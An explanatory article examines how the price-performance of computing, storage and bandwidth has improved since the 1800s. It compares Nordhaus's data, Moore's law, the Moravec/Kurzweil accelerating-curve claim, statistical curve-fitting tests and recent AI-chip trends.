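# How smoothly computing, storage and bandwidth have become cheaper

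## What price-performance measures and how a jump is counted

The price-performance of a computing technology is the amount of a stated capability that one inflation-adjusted dollar buys. The capability is calculations per second for a processor, bytes of storage for a disk or memory chip, and bits per second for a communication line. The economist Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, estimated that the cost of a calculation fell by a factor of about seven trillion between 1850 and 2006. Several quite different technologies produced that fall, one after another. Anyone who wants to extrapolate it needs to know whether it was smooth or came in jumps, and the answer depends a good deal on which unit of performance, price and earlier trend one chooses.

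### Units of performance

Before the Second World War commercial calculating machines did little except add, so Nordhaus rates them mainly by how fast they added. His unit is the performance of a person with pencil and paper who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies them in 80. Later machines need other measures. A common one for mainframe computers was MIPS, millions of machine instructions per second. A processor's MIPS rating is the number of times its internal clock ticks per second, in millions, divided by the average number of ticks per instruction. A machine with 10 million ticks a second and five ticks per instruction runs at 2 MIPS.

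Scientific computing and AI rely on floating-point operations, which are arithmetic on numbers with a fractional part. FLOP/s is the rate at which a machine performs them. (FLOPs, without the slash, usually means a total count, such as the work in one training run.) Interpreting the rate requires knowing the numerical precision, which is the number of bits that store each number. TOP500, which ranks the world's fastest supercomputers, specifies 64-bit additions or multiplications in its *Frequently Asked Questions*. The chart in Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses 32 bits, enough for about seven decimal digits. Recent AI chips also calculate with 8 or even 4 bits, and the same chip can perform many more of these shorter operations per second.

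The growth rate depends on the unit, so a claim that computing became cheaper at some rate is incomplete unless it names the operation. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015), which compared several datasets, estimated that MIPS per dollar had grown tenfold about every five years since the 1940s (roughly 58% a year), and FLOP/s per dollar tenfold every 7.7 years (roughly 35% a year).

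### The successive technologies

A paradigm here is one underlying technology for performing a function. Nordhaus starts with calculation by hand, which he dates as lasting until about 1900. The later paradigms are machines, which differ in how one part controls another. His date ranges are based on the technologies in his study, and they overlap.

- Mechanical calculators (1623 to 1945): gears and levers push one another, and a full turn of one wheel moves the next wheel on by a digit.
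- Electromechanical machines (1902 to 1950): electric current drives moving parts such as counting wheels.
- Relays (1939 to 1944): current in a coil creates a magnetic pull that opens or closes a metal contact in another circuit.
- Vacuum tubes (1942 to 1961): the voltage on a wire grid blocks or passes a stream of electrons, with no moving parts.
- Transistors (1956 to 1979): a small electrical signal at one terminal turns a current through a solid semiconductor on or off.
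- Integrated circuits, including the microprocessor (1971 to the present): the switch is still a transistor, but the manufacturer forms many of them, with their wiring, on a single chip. Integrated circuits themselves go back to about 1961; 1971 is the date of the first microprocessor, a whole processor on one chip.

### Logarithmic charts and doubling times

Teaching slides from UMBC, a university in Maryland, set the performance per unit cost of vacuum-tube computers in 1951 at 1. They give 35 for transistor machines in 1965, 900 for integrated circuits in 1975 and 2.4 million for the far denser chips of 1995. On an ordinary chart, the first three points would all look like zero. On a logarithmic chart, equal distances represent equal multiples, so the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100, and the 1975 point is a little under halfway up to the 1995 point.

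Exponential growth, by the same percentage every year, makes a straight line on such a chart. A line that curves upward means super-exponential growth, in which the percentage rises and the doubling time, the time a quantity takes to double, shrinks.

Converting a percentage into a doubling time takes one line of arithmetic. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought about 49% more performance each year from 2023 to 2025. After *t* years at that rate a dollar buys 1.49^*t* times as much. This reaches 2 when

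*t* = ln 2 / ln 1.49 = 0.693 / 0.399 ≈ 1.7 years,

where ln is the natural logarithm. The 0.399 is the logarithmic growth rate, and economists often quote it as a percentage in its own right. Nordhaus does so throughout, which is worth remembering when comparing sources: a quantity that doubles every year grows by 100% in everyday terms and by 69% in his. Prices add another trap, because a 49% yearly rise in price-performance is the same thing as a 33% yearly fall in the price of a fixed amount of computing.

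Adjusting for inflation removes the part of a price change caused by money losing value. In unadjusted dollars, Epoch AI's figure is 45% a year, a doubling every 1.9 years. The adjustment is small over three years of fast growth, but over a century the choice of index becomes important. Nordhaus's factor of seven trillion measures the fall in the price of computing relative to the general price level. Relative to wages, which rose much faster than prices, the fall is about ten times larger.

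### What Moore claimed

People often call the whole trend "Moore's law", but Gordon Moore, who ran research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor and later co-founded Intel, made a narrower claim. *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965) starts from the cost of each component on a chip. Moore's *1995 SPIE Speech* defines a component as a transistor, resistor, diode or capacitor. Adding components spreads the cost of the silicon and its package over more of them, but past some point so many chips are defective that the cost per component rises again. In 1965, that cost was lowest at about 50 components per chip. Moore observed that this number had roughly doubled every year and expected it to keep doubling for at least ten years, reaching 65,000 in 1975.

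Even the original article forecast different rates of change for component count and cost. Moore expected the cost of making a component to fall to a tenth of its level by 1970. Over the same five years, he expected the number of components per circuit at which each one costs least to make to rise twentyfold, to about 1,000.

Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, examined why the complexity of the most advanced chips on sale had grown about 65,000-fold since 1959. He attributed a factor of about 20 to larger chips, about 32 to finer lines, and the remaining factor of roughly 100 to "circuit and device cleverness", chiefly packing components closer together and wasting less area between them. He thought such cleverness could contribute only perhaps another factor of four, so he expected growth to slow to a doubling every two years by the end of the decade.

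Both papers describe a doubling in the number of components on a chip, and neither gives the 18-month period that Nordhaus attributes to Moore. The link to speed came from a separate regularity, Dennard scaling, in which smaller transistors ran faster at lower voltage without producing more heat per unit of chip area. Moore's law could therefore hold even if processor speeds did not rise. The Computer History Museum's *1965*, a short account of the law's origin, describes Moore's forecast as a self-fulfilling prophecy that chip engineers worked to meet.

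### Jumps, breaks and reversals

A jump is a sudden gain that puts a metric ahead of its earlier trend, which appears as a step up on a logarithmic chart. A break in slope is a lasting change in the growth rate. It makes the line steeper or flatter and can occur without a jump, as in Moore's 1975 forecast. A reversal is an actual loss, not just slow growth. A dollar buys less than it did before, as happened with memory chips in 2025 and 2026.

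A jump and a break in a trend can happen together. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) searched for abrupt progress in 38 technological trends, including the highest temperature at which any known material conducts electricity without resistance. In 1987, a new ceramic put that record 140 years ahead of its trend. The pace of improvement also rose, from 0.41 to 5.7 degrees a year.

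AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* sets out the rule behind figures such as "140 years". The size of a jump is the number of years that the progress since the previous data point would have taken at the earlier rate, minus the years that actually passed. Suppose a metric stood at 600, had been gaining 2 units a year, and reached 800 five years later. The 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years at the earlier rate, so the jump is 95 years. Because the rule subtracts the years that passed, there is no jump if a metric stays flat for a century and then gains the whole century's expected progress at once, which only returns it to its earlier trend.

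For exponential growth the same rule becomes

jump in years = ln(gain over trend) / *g*,

where the gain over trend is the actual value divided by the value the earlier trend would have reached by that date, and *g* is the earlier logarithmic growth rate. Take a chip that offers four times the performance per dollar of the best one a year before, in a field that had been improving by 49% a year. The trend predicted 1.49, so the gain over trend is 4 / 1.49, or 2.68. Its logarithm is 0.987, and dividing by 0.399 gives a jump of about 2.5 years.

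AI Impacts calls a jump moderate if it equals at least ten years of progress at the previous rate, and large if it equals at least a hundred. In a field growing at 49% a year, a ten-year jump requires a product 54 times better than the trend. In a field growing at 3% a year, the fourfold chip would count as a jump of 46 years. A finding of "no jumps" in computing therefore doesn't rule out improvements that would look very large in almost any other field.

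The harder problem is choosing the earlier trend to compare against. In Epoch AI's series, AI chips bought in 2025 gave on average 91% more performance per dollar than those bought in 2024, but how large a jump that was depends heavily on the trend chosen.

| Assumed earlier trend | Growth per year | Size of the 2025 jump |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 to mid-2024 | 6% | 10.1 years |
| Purchases in 2024 against 2023 | 23% | 2.1 years |
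| Whole series, 2023 to 2025 | 49% | 0.6 years |

None of these baselines is satisfactory. Eighteen months is a very short history, two yearly averages are hardly a trend, and the 49% rate already includes the year under test. The sensible conclusion is that 2025 was a fast year, but the series is too short to support a claim of a ten-year jump.

Longer records have a similar weakness, because the assumed shape of the curve matters as well as its slope. AI Impacts found eleven moderate jumps in the tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships between 1637 and 1876 when it assumed linear or exponential growth, but none when it assumed a hyperbolic curve, which steepens towards a vertical line. The same change of curve moved the SS *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship of 1858, from about 400 years ahead of trend to 11 or 13. By default, the project treats a trend as linear or exponential unless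 it is very clearly something else. It calls a jump "robust" only if a researcher judged it to be well outside any plausible continuation of the past, which is a reasonable safeguard but still subjective.

### Which product, which speed, which price

A price-performance series can track the best product available at each date or the average purchase. Epoch AI estimates that, at the end of 2025, the average dollar spent on AI chips bought 1.4 trillion bit-operations per second (operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each), while a dollar spent on Google's TPU v6e bought 3.6 trillion. A best-product series rises on the day a better chip goes on sale, while the average rises only as buyers switch. Most of the average's rise in 2025 came from spending moving to Nvidia's new Blackwell chips, whose individual price-performance hardly changed over the year.

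Speed is also hard to measure. Most long series use theoretical peak performance, which Netlib's *Theoretical Peak Performance* defines as an upper limit on speed. Real programs run slower because they wait for data and for other chips. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) reported that training jobs on a group of Nvidia's own large clusters averaged about 20% of peak over two weeks, below the 35% to 50% that engineers consider healthy. Only about a fifth of the workloads reported this figure, and some reported it wrongly. One job on 288 chips reported 54% when hardware counters measured 26%. Growth in peak performance is still a fair guide to what users gain if programs keep reaching the same share of peak. But if that share fell from 40% to 20% while peak performance per dollar doubled, users would gain nothing.

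Sources also differ in what they count as the price. Nordhaus includes the costs of both owning and running a machine, while Our World in Data counts only the purchase price, leaving out electricity and cooling. The purchase price can also be far above the production cost. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA's B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* compares that estimate for one Blackwell chip with reported selling prices of $30,000 to $40,000. The production figure excludes research and development, software and networking, so the difference is not all profit, but prices could still change a lot without any change in the technology. If Nvidia cut its margin on a $32,000 chip from 80% to 50%, the price would drop to $12,800 and price-performance would rise 2.5-fold, equal to 2.3 years of progress at 49% a year.

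The same gap affects comparisons between companies. Google and Amazon designed their AI chips mainly for their own data centres, so Epoch AI prices those chips at what the companies pay their manufacturing partners, but prices Nvidia's chips at what customers pay Nvidia. Part of the TPU's lead over the average purchase therefore comes from leaving out Google's margin while including Nvidia's.

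## The claim of one accelerating curve since 1900

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, and the inventor and author Ray Kurzweil each plotted how much computing $1,000 had bought since 1900. Both saw a single curve that continued through every change of technology and bent upwards on a logarithmic chart, which means the growth rate had itself been growing.

### What the charts plot

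In *ROBOT*, Moravec (1998) plotted MIPS per $1,000 for 150 machines built between 1900 and 1997. By his estimate, mechanical and electromechanical calculators brought a thousandfold gain over hand calculation between 1900 and 1940. The next 40 years brought a millionfold gain, or a doubling every two years. The summary of the book's third chapter, *Power and Presence* (1998), gives doubling times of two years from the 1950s to the 1970s, 18 months in the 1980s and one year in the 1990s. Moravec rated the human brain at 100 million MIPS, and in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) he predicted that cheap hardware would match it in the 2020s.

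Kurzweil's version covers five paradigms, from electromechanical calculators to integrated circuits. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he calls the pattern "double" exponential growth, in which the growth rate itself rises exponentially. The source note for his chart, *Exponential Growth of Computing, Twentieth Through Twenty-first Century*, lists Moravec's data file and one of Moravec's earlier books, so the chart is not independent support for Moravec's.

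Kurzweil also had a theoretical argument, set out in the *Singularity is Near* appendix. Let *V* be computing power and *W* the knowledge of how to build computers. He assumes that *V* is proportional to *W*, and that people add to *W* at a rate proportional to *V*, because they use computers to design better ones. Then d*W*/d*t* = *kW*, which gives ordinary exponential growth. If the resources devoted to computing also grow exponentially, *k* becomes *k*e^(*ct*), and the solution is

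ln *W* = (*k*/*c*) e^(*ct*) + constant.

The logarithm of computing power now contains an exponential, hence the name.

The result depends heavily on the first assumption. Kurzweil calls it conservative because innovations usually multiply computing power instead of adding to it. But if each unit of knowledge multiplies *V* by a fixed factor, the growth rate of *V* becomes proportional to *V*, and the curve is a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. If improvements get harder to find as knowledge accumulates, growth can be slower than exponential. The theory therefore can't establish the shape of the curve, so the claim depends on the data.

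### Moravec's formula

Moravec needed one scale for machines as different as an adding machine and a workstation. Nordhaus (2002), in *The Progress of Computing*, gives his formula as

computer power = 0.05 × (6 + log₂ memory + word length) / ((7 × add time + multiply time) / 8).

The numerator is an estimate of how many bits of information one operation delivers. Less likely outcomes carry more information. An outcome with probability *p* carries −log₂ *p* bits, so a result that is equally likely to be any of 2³² numbers carries 32 bits.

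- Word length is the number of bits the machine handles as one unit.
- Log₂ memory is the number of bits needed to point to one place in memory. Doubling the memory adds one bit.
- The 6 is a fixed allowance, the same for every machine.
- The denominator is the average time per operation, in a mix of seven additions to one multiplication.
- The 0.05 converts the result to the scale of later benchmarks, on which a VAX 11/780 minicomputer rates 1 MIPS.

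Nordhaus illustrates the formula with a machine that has 32-bit words and 640 bits of memory, performs 20 million additions a second, and takes five times as long to multiply. He rates it at one million units, roughly 1 MIPS, but the formula as printed gives about 31 million. If the error is in the constant, it changes every machine's rating by the same factor and does not affect the growth rates.

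The score depends mostly on speed. Halving both times doubles it, while expanding the memory of a 32-bit machine from about a thousand bits to a billion raises it by only about 40%. The formula leaves out software and most of the operations that modern computers perform.

The data behind the curve were weaker than they look on the chart. Nordhaus found that Moravec had documented little and that some of his figures were wrong, so he checked them against original sources and compiled his own data on 187 devices. Even then, estimates for a single early machine could differ by a factor of three, and he warned of large errors for the whole period from 1890 to 1945. The claim of acceleration depends on those years to show that growth was once slow.

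### How the choice of machines affects the bend

In most decades Moravec's points form a wide band, but in the 1990s they bunch near its upper edge. He thought stronger competition was squeezing out underperforming machines. Hal (1999), a contributor to a mailing-list discussion of a talk by Kurzweil, replied that this undercuts the claim of acceleration, because the middle of the band rises faster than the best machine when weak machines disappear. Hal argued that if the missing machines were restored, the data would fit slow growth up to 1940, fast growth to 1960, and slightly slower but constant growth afterwards. Nordhaus also saw the spread of prices shrink markedly over the century, so the narrowing is probably real, though Hal did not estimate how much of the apparent acceleration it explains.

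Plotting only the best machine of each period avoids this problem. In *The Moore's Law Update for 128 Years* (2024), the venture capitalist Jurvetson extends Kurzweil's chart this way, leaving out what he calls "thousands of invisible dots below the line". He reports a 10²¹-fold gain in computation per dollar, which is about 70 doublings, or one every 1.8 years on average.

A frontier chart has its own selection problem, because someone has to decide what counts as the same capability. Jurvetson's recent points move from graphics chips to chips designed for neural networks, and he notes that Nvidia's Hopper generation owes its place partly to 8-bit performance. A chart that held numerical precision fixed would rise less in recent years. His top right point is a prediction for 2026 of what a chip from the company Mythic would achieve on a newer manufacturing process.

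### A statistical test on six series

In *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (2011), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues formally tested the claim of acceleration. They used six data series that the engineers Koh and Magee had published in 2006, five of which go back to the nineteenth century. Storage, bandwidth and calculation speed each have two series, one that ignores cost and one that accounts for it in 2004 dollars. The technologies range from punch cards to optical disks for storage, from single cables to optical cables for bandwidth, and from mechanical calculators to integrated circuits for calculation.

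The analysis keeps only points that beat every earlier point. This excludes poor machines, so Hal's objection is much weaker here.

Koh and Magee had fitted straight lines to the logarithm of performance. Nagy and colleagues found that two assumptions behind that method failed: the trend was not straight, and the errors were not independent. When one record lies above the trend, the next is likely to do so too, and treating the two as separate evidence would overstate certainty. They therefore let the errors be correlated, with a correlation that fades as the gap in years grows, and fitted a more flexible curve:

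*y*(*t*) = (1 + λ(α + β*t*))^(1/λ).

Here *y* is performance, α sets the level and β the pace. The shape parameter λ (lambda) sets the curvature. As λ approaches zero, the formula becomes the plain exponential e^(α + β*t*). A positive λ means growth slower than exponential, and a negative λ means growth faster than exponential. The doubling time at any moment is

0.693 × (1 + λ(α + β*t*)) / β,

which changes by 0.693 × λ years with every year that passes. With λ at −0.05, to take an invented value, a doubling time of two years would shrink by about 0.035 years annually and reach zero after 58 years. At that point the curve is infinite.

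In all six series λ was below zero at a statistically significant level, so Nagy and colleagues rejected the plain exponential. The margins of error were too wide for them to usefully date when each fitted curve would reach infinite performance. Since infinite performance is physically impossible, any hyperbolic trend has to break down before then.

They then compared the hyperbola with two rivals. One was Kurzweil's double exponential. The other joined two exponentials with different rates at a breakpoint chosen by the fitting procedure. They scored each curve with the Bayesian information criterion,

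BIC = *k* ln *n* − 2 ln *L*,

where *k* is the number of adjustable parameters, *n* the number of data points and *L* the likelihood of the data under the fitted curve. A lower score is better, and the first term penalises curves that fit well only because they have more parameters to adjust.

| Curve | Parameters | Behaviour of the growth rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 4 | Constant | Rejected in all six series |
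| Hyperbola | 5 | Rises to infinity at a finite date | Reference curve |
| Double exponential | 5 | Rises by a fixed percentage each year | Worse BIC than the hyperbola in four of six |
| Two-piece exponential | 6 | One constant rate, then another | Better BIC than the hyperbola in five of six |

The last three curves fit too similarly to choose a winner. This weakens the case for Kurzweil's curve more than the headline result suggests, because a two-piece exponential with a faster second piece also fits the century better than a plain exponential, even though its growth rate is constant after the breakpoint. The test shows that growth was faster late in the record than early in it, but not whether it was still speeding up at the end. Nordhaus, for example, sees a break in the history of computing in the 1940s. Nagy and colleagues doubted that a two-piece curve would predict well, because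 a model that allows one change of trend gives no reason to rule out another.

The test is also not fully independent of Moravec, since AI Impacts reports that Koh and Magee took their data on MIPS per dollar largely from him. The storage and bandwidth series cover things his chart does not, so they are better evidence that acceleration was common across information technology.

### Why equally good fits give different forecasts

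Past data do little to distinguish a hyperbola from a double exponential. Suppose price-performance now doubles every two years and its growth rate is rising by 1.5% a year. If both curves match those figures and today's level, they would have differed by a factor of 2.1 fifty years ago. Estimates for some of Nordhaus's early machines differ by a factor of three, so noise could easily hide that gap.

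Over the next 50 years, the double exponential predicts a 160-billion-fold gain and the hyperbola an 81-trillion-fold gain, about 500 times as much. The hyperbola becomes infinite 17 years after that period ends. A two-piece exponential that is already past its break and keeps doubling every two years predicts only a 34-million-fold gain over the same 50 years.

The asymmetry arises because the curves differ mainly in how the growth rate responds to further growth. Growth rates were lower in the past and the differences between them had little effect, but each difference compounds as the curves are projected forward. A decade or two of new data can rule a curve out, while more data from the distant past would help only if they were very precise.

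### What people meant by "exponential"

In *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*, the Finnish researcher Tuomi reviewed the different versions of Moore's law and argued that people had stretched it well beyond Moore's original assumptions. According to the economist Arnold Kling's summary of the argument, the data tend to show doubling times nearer three years than 18 months, whichever version is used. Over 30 years, doubling every 18 months gives a millionfold gain, while doubling every three years gives a thousandfold gain. Tuomi also saw progress in computing as a response to demand, whereas Jurvetson holds that computing power has compounded independently of the economy. If Tuomi is right, forecasters have to consider who will pay for the next improvement as well as extend the trend line.

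Kurzweil replied to Tuomi by comparing two computers he had used. The one he used at MIT in 1967 ran at a quarter of a MIPS and cost several million dollars, while one he had bought recently ran at 1,000 MIPS and cost $2,000. Kurzweil wrote that these machines could never have existed if Tuomi were right.

If the first price is taken as $3 million and the second purchase as around 2003, price-performance in the example rose six-millionfold before adjusting for inflation, doubling about every 1.6 years. But two data points give only an average growth rate. Growth between them could have been steady, sped up, slowed down or come in a few jumps, and Tuomi had questioned the shape of that path.

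Muehlhauser and Rieber (2014), in *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, concluded that Tuomi and Kurzweil meant different things by "exponential". Tuomi used the word strictly, for growth at a constant percentage rate, while Kurzweil used it loosely, for very fast growth, and wrongly took Tuomi to be claiming that progress was linear. Kurzweil had also written that "every aspect" of information technology grows exponentially, although he knew that processor clock speeds had stopped doing so in 2004. Muehlhauser and Rieber found that computations per dollar were still growing roughly exponentially in 2014, but memory and disk prices had departed from their earlier trends. They could not find the data behind Kurzweil's chart of 1900 to 2010 or tell whether he had adjusted it for inflation, so they extended Koh and Magee's series instead.

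### Growth rates in different datasets

AI Impacts based its long-run rates on four datasets: the series by Muehlhauser and Rieber, a 2001 version of Nordhaus's study, an appendix by Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) to a report on emulating the brain, and a Wikipedia list of the cheapest hardware able to reach a billion FLOP/s.

| Dataset | Measure per dollar | Years per tenfold gain | Main source of data |
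|---|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus | Standard operations, close to MIPS | About 5, since 1940 | Largely Moravec |
| Muehlhauser and Rieber | MIPS | About 5, since 1940 | Koh and Magee, largely Moravec |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | MIPS | 5.6 | McCallum |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | FLOP/s | 7.7 | McCallum |
| Wikipedia list | FLOP/s | About 4 | Few entries before 1997 |

The agreement on five to six years for MIPS is less impressive because the estimates' sources overlap, as the last column shows. Two of the three estimates rest mainly on Moravec. The third uses a collection by John McCallum, which Nordhaus also used for recent machines in his 2002 paper. AI Impacts considered the Wikipedia list dubious because many of its figures lacked support.

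The datasets differ most for the years before 1940. Moravec's thousandfold gain in 40 years is equivalent to a tenfold gain about every 13 years. Muehlhauser and Rieber's series shows a tenfold gain every 20 years, and AI Impacts interprets Nordhaus's data as showing negative growth early on.

The rate also did not climb steadily after 1940. In Nordhaus's 2001 data, growth was below 30% a year in the 1960s and 1970s and about 80% from 1980. Sandberg and Bostrom also found a slowdown, which they placed in the 1970s and 1980s. Moravec's sequence of ever shorter doubling times does not show this slowdown. A later one fits the accelerating curve even less well. AI Impacts found that, between 2011 and 2017, the cheapest hardware for 32-bit calculation was improving at a rate of only tenfold every 10 to 16 years.

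### The thousandfold forecast for 2030

The most direct test of the claim is a forecast that can now be partly checked. *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, extended Kurzweil's chart with one new point, an AMD graphics card that performed 21.4 trillion FLOP/s for $270. The post fitted a double exponential by eye, which gave a current doubling time of 0.93 years. Extrapolated to 2030, this curve predicted that computing would become roughly 1,000 times cheaper, while an ordinary exponential predicted about ten times. The post argued that estimates with longer doubling times looked only at graphics chips, one paradigm nearing its limit, and that a new paradigm would restore the long-term trend.

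To gain a thousandfold in seven years, as the accelerating forecast has it, price-performance must rise 2.7-fold every year. The ordinary forecast of a tenfold gain requires a rise of 39% a year. Epoch AI estimated that the price-performance of AI chips rose 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, after inflation. Over seven years, that pace gives a 16-fold gain, which is a little above the ordinary forecast and about a sixtieth of the accelerating one. Since two years at that pace give only a 2.2-fold gain, price-performance would have to rise 3.4-fold in each of the remaining five years to reach a thousandfold gain by 2030.

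Epoch AI's figure tracks average purchases, whereas the forecast concerned the best product available. The best products also fell short of the forecast. The AMD card offered about 2.5 trillion bit-operations per second per dollar in 2023, and Google's TPU v6e offered 3.6 trillion at the end of 2025, only 1.4 times as much. The comparison is rough, since a gaming card has far less memory than a data-centre chip and slower links to other chips.

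Readers of the post suggested that falling profit margins could speed up the gains. Even if Nvidia gave up its whole margin, which one reader reported as 80% to 90%, that one-time gain and seven years of growth at 49% a year would together reach about 160-fold at most.

The post's author also argued that exponential forecasts made at any time in the past century would have proved too low within a decade, but recent decades don't support this. One commenter, a former chip designer, used a later version of the Wikipedia list to time successive hundredfold gains in price-performance, which took six years from 1997, then nine, then 11. By those figures, price-performance rose about 10,000-fold between 2003 and 2023. Moravec's yearly doubling would have produced a millionfold rise, even without further acceleration.

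Kurzweil's own forecast now also looks too optimistic. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, he expected $1,000 to buy about 10¹⁷ computations per second in the early 2030s. The AMD card gave about 8 × 10¹³ for that money in 2023. Growth of 49% a year would reach his figure in about 2041, or some years earlier counting the shorter 8-bit operations that AI chips now perform.

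## Whether the trend broke in the 1940s

Nordhaus sees two trends in the history of computing, whereas Moravec and Kurzweil saw one accelerating curve. In his 2007 study, the inflation-adjusted cost of a calculation hardly changed in the decades before the Second World War, then fell by more than a third a year on average from about 1944. Vacuum tubes were replacing moving parts at the same time, so price-performance may also have made a one-time jump in the 1940s, in addition to the change in slope.

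### How Nordhaus joined the measurements

The study covers 253 devices. No single test suits both an adding machine and a modern PC, so Nordhaus chained several measures together.

- Up to about 1944 he mainly used addition time. If a machine could not multiply, he assumed that its operator multiplied by repeated addition.
- For 1944 to 1972 he used an index that Kenneth Knight of the RAND Corporation published in 1966. Knight timed five kinds of operation and weighted them by their frequency in 100 scientific problems and nine commercial programs. The index rises with word length and memory, and falls with the time a machine needs to calculate and to move data in and out.
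- For later machines he used MIPS and then benchmarks, which are standard test programs. The last of these, SPEC, includes playing chess, compressing files and simulating the flow of fluids.

The VAX 11/780, the 1-MIPS minicomputer, links the old scale to the new one. Nordhaus estimates that it was about 150 million times as fast as a person with pencil and paper.

An index chained over so many steps could drift, so the economist Ray Fair ran the oldest tasks on a recent Dell computer. It took 315 seconds to do a trillion additions of five-digit numbers and 60 seconds to do 100 billion multiplications. By Moravec's formula, that is 470 billion times manual speed, compared with 410 billion from the chained index. The two ends of the chain agree well, but the test can't show whether the machines in the middle, including those of the 1940s, are rated correctly.

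Nordhaus calculated a computer's hourly cost by taking 10% of its purchase price each year for interest and 10% for depreciation, dividing the total by 2,000 hours of use, and adding operating costs. The table of machines in his 2002 version lists ENIAC, the American electronic computer of 1946, at $487,000, or $3.3 million in 1996 dollars. Interest and depreciation on that price come to $330 an hour, and operating costs add less than 5%.

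The proportions are reversed for a desk calculator such as the Marchant Model M of 1935, where operating costs, essentially the clerk's time, make up 93% of the cost of a calculation. That helps to explain why costs fell so little before the war. The Marchant and the Burroughs Model 9 of 1905 both added about 0.3 numbers a second, but by the figures in the table, an hour of operation cost about twice as much in 1935, after adjusting for inflation. As long as a person had to enter every number, rising wages could cancel out improvements in the machine.

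The operator also limited the speed. In a 1909 comparison by the Burroughs company, a clerk took nine minutes to add a column of figures by hand and a minute and a half by machine. In Tokyo in 1946, an abacus champion competed against the US Army's most expert operator of an electric calculator in Japan. Adding 50 numbers took 75 seconds on the abacus and 120 on the calculator.

### Growth before and after the break

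Nordhaus estimated growth with a spline regression, which fits straight lines to the logarithm of cost and lets the slope change at chosen dates, here 1945 and every ten years after. The table gives his logarithmic rates with the equivalent ordinary growth and doubling times.

| Period | Yearly fall in cost (logarithmic) | Yearly growth in price-performance | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6% | 0.6% | 116 years |
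| 1945–55 | 45.1% | 57% | 1.5 years |
| 1955–65 | 42.5% | 53% | 1.6 years |
| 1965–75 | 36.3% | 44% | 1.9 years |
| 1975–85 | 21.6% | 24% | 3.2 years |
| 1985–95 | 74.3% | 110% | 0.9 years |
| From 1995 | 60.8% | 84% | 1.1 years |

A separate test put the most likely date of the break at 1944, though the data were not enough to distinguish that year reliably from neighbouring years. The 2002 version had put the break at 1940.

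The pre-war rate is much less certain than the later ones. Its standard error is 1.0 percentage points, larger than the 0.6% estimate, so the true rate could easily be zero. In the 2002 version, the estimate had the opposite sign, with costs rising by 1.5% a year before 1940.

The speed-up in 1985 was at least as large as the one in 1945 (53 logarithmic percentage points against 45), although microprocessors were in use both before and after 1985. Nordhaus could not establish exactly when or why growth slowed in the 1960s and 1970s.

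This kind of regression can detect a change in slope but not a jump. Each line must begin where the previous one ends, so if costs had dropped suddenly in 1946 and then fallen slowly, the table would still show a steep decline for 1945–55. Researchers also choose the dates at which the slope may change partly for convenience. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, applied the method to recent processors and chose 2015 as one of their dates because it spaced the periods roughly evenly.

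### Speed rose far more than price-performance

Nordhaus also gives the median machine of each period, which lets readers separate speed from cost. He measures cost as the price of the work a person with pencil and paper would do in a million seconds, or 278 hours.

Between 1900–39 and 1940–49, median computing power rose about 94-fold, from 17.8 to 1,670 times manual speed. The cost of the 278 hours' work fell only about 3.6-fold, from $91.60 to $25.70 in 2006 dollars, because an hour on one of the new machines cost roughly 26 times as much. In the 2002 version, a typical machine cost about $6,000 around 1940 and $2 million around 1950, in 1996 dollars.

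Measuring cost in hours of wages gives a larger fall, about tenfold.

The entry for 1950–59 looks like a misprint. It gives a cost of $76.40, which would mean that calculation became three times as expensive just as electronic computers spread. But Nordhaus's table of growth rates shows costs falling by 38.9% a year between the 1940s and the 1950s, and the cost in hours of wages drops from 3.17 to 0.07. A cost of $0.764 fits both figures and the growth rate for the following decade, so the printed exponent probably has the wrong sign.

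With that correction, power rose 71-fold from the 1940s to the 1950s and cost fell 34-fold. Most of the gain in price-performance therefore came after the first electronic machines appeared, and during the 1940s buyers were mostly paying for speed.

According to *The electronic computers part 4* (2017), a history of the period, designing the atomic bomb at Los Alamos required so much calculation that twenty people with desk calculators could not keep up. Punched-card equipment from IBM did not solve the problem, and neither did the better equipment IBM delivered in 1944.

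### From relays to vacuum tubes

The 2002 table lists individual machines, so it shows more clearly than the medians where the fall in cost came from. Its last column gives the cost of a million standard operations in 1996 dollars, which is a different scale from the 2007 medians. A million operations done by hand in 1890 cost $16,400.

| Machine | Year | Technology | Additions per second | Multiplications per second | Price at the time | Cost per million operations |
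|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marchant Model M | 1935 | Mechanical | 0.3 | 0.1 | $377 | $9,250 |
| Zuse Z3 | 1941 | Relays | 1.7 | 0.3 | $6,500 | $1,360 |
| Harvard Mark I | 1944 | Relays | 3.3 | 0.17 | $200,000 | $15,200 |
| ENIAC | 1946 | Vacuum tubes | 5,000 | 385 | $487,000 | $65 |
| IBM 604 | 1948 | Vacuum tubes | 2,000 | 71 | $29,600 | $15 |
| EDSAC | 1949 | Vacuum tubes | 710 | 190 | $100,000 | $12 |
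| Univac I | 1951 | Vacuum tubes | 3,500 | 520 | $750,000 | $25 |

Vacuum tubes have no moving parts, so they could switch far faster than relays. The Harvard Mark I, which used relays, ran at about three cycles a second, while ENIAC, which used tubes, ran at about 100,000. ENIAC added about 1,500 times as fast as the Mark I and multiplied more than 2,000 times as fast, for about twice the price after adjusting for inflation. By Nordhaus's rating, which also counts memory and other features, a calculation on ENIAC cost about 1/230 as much as one on the Mark I.

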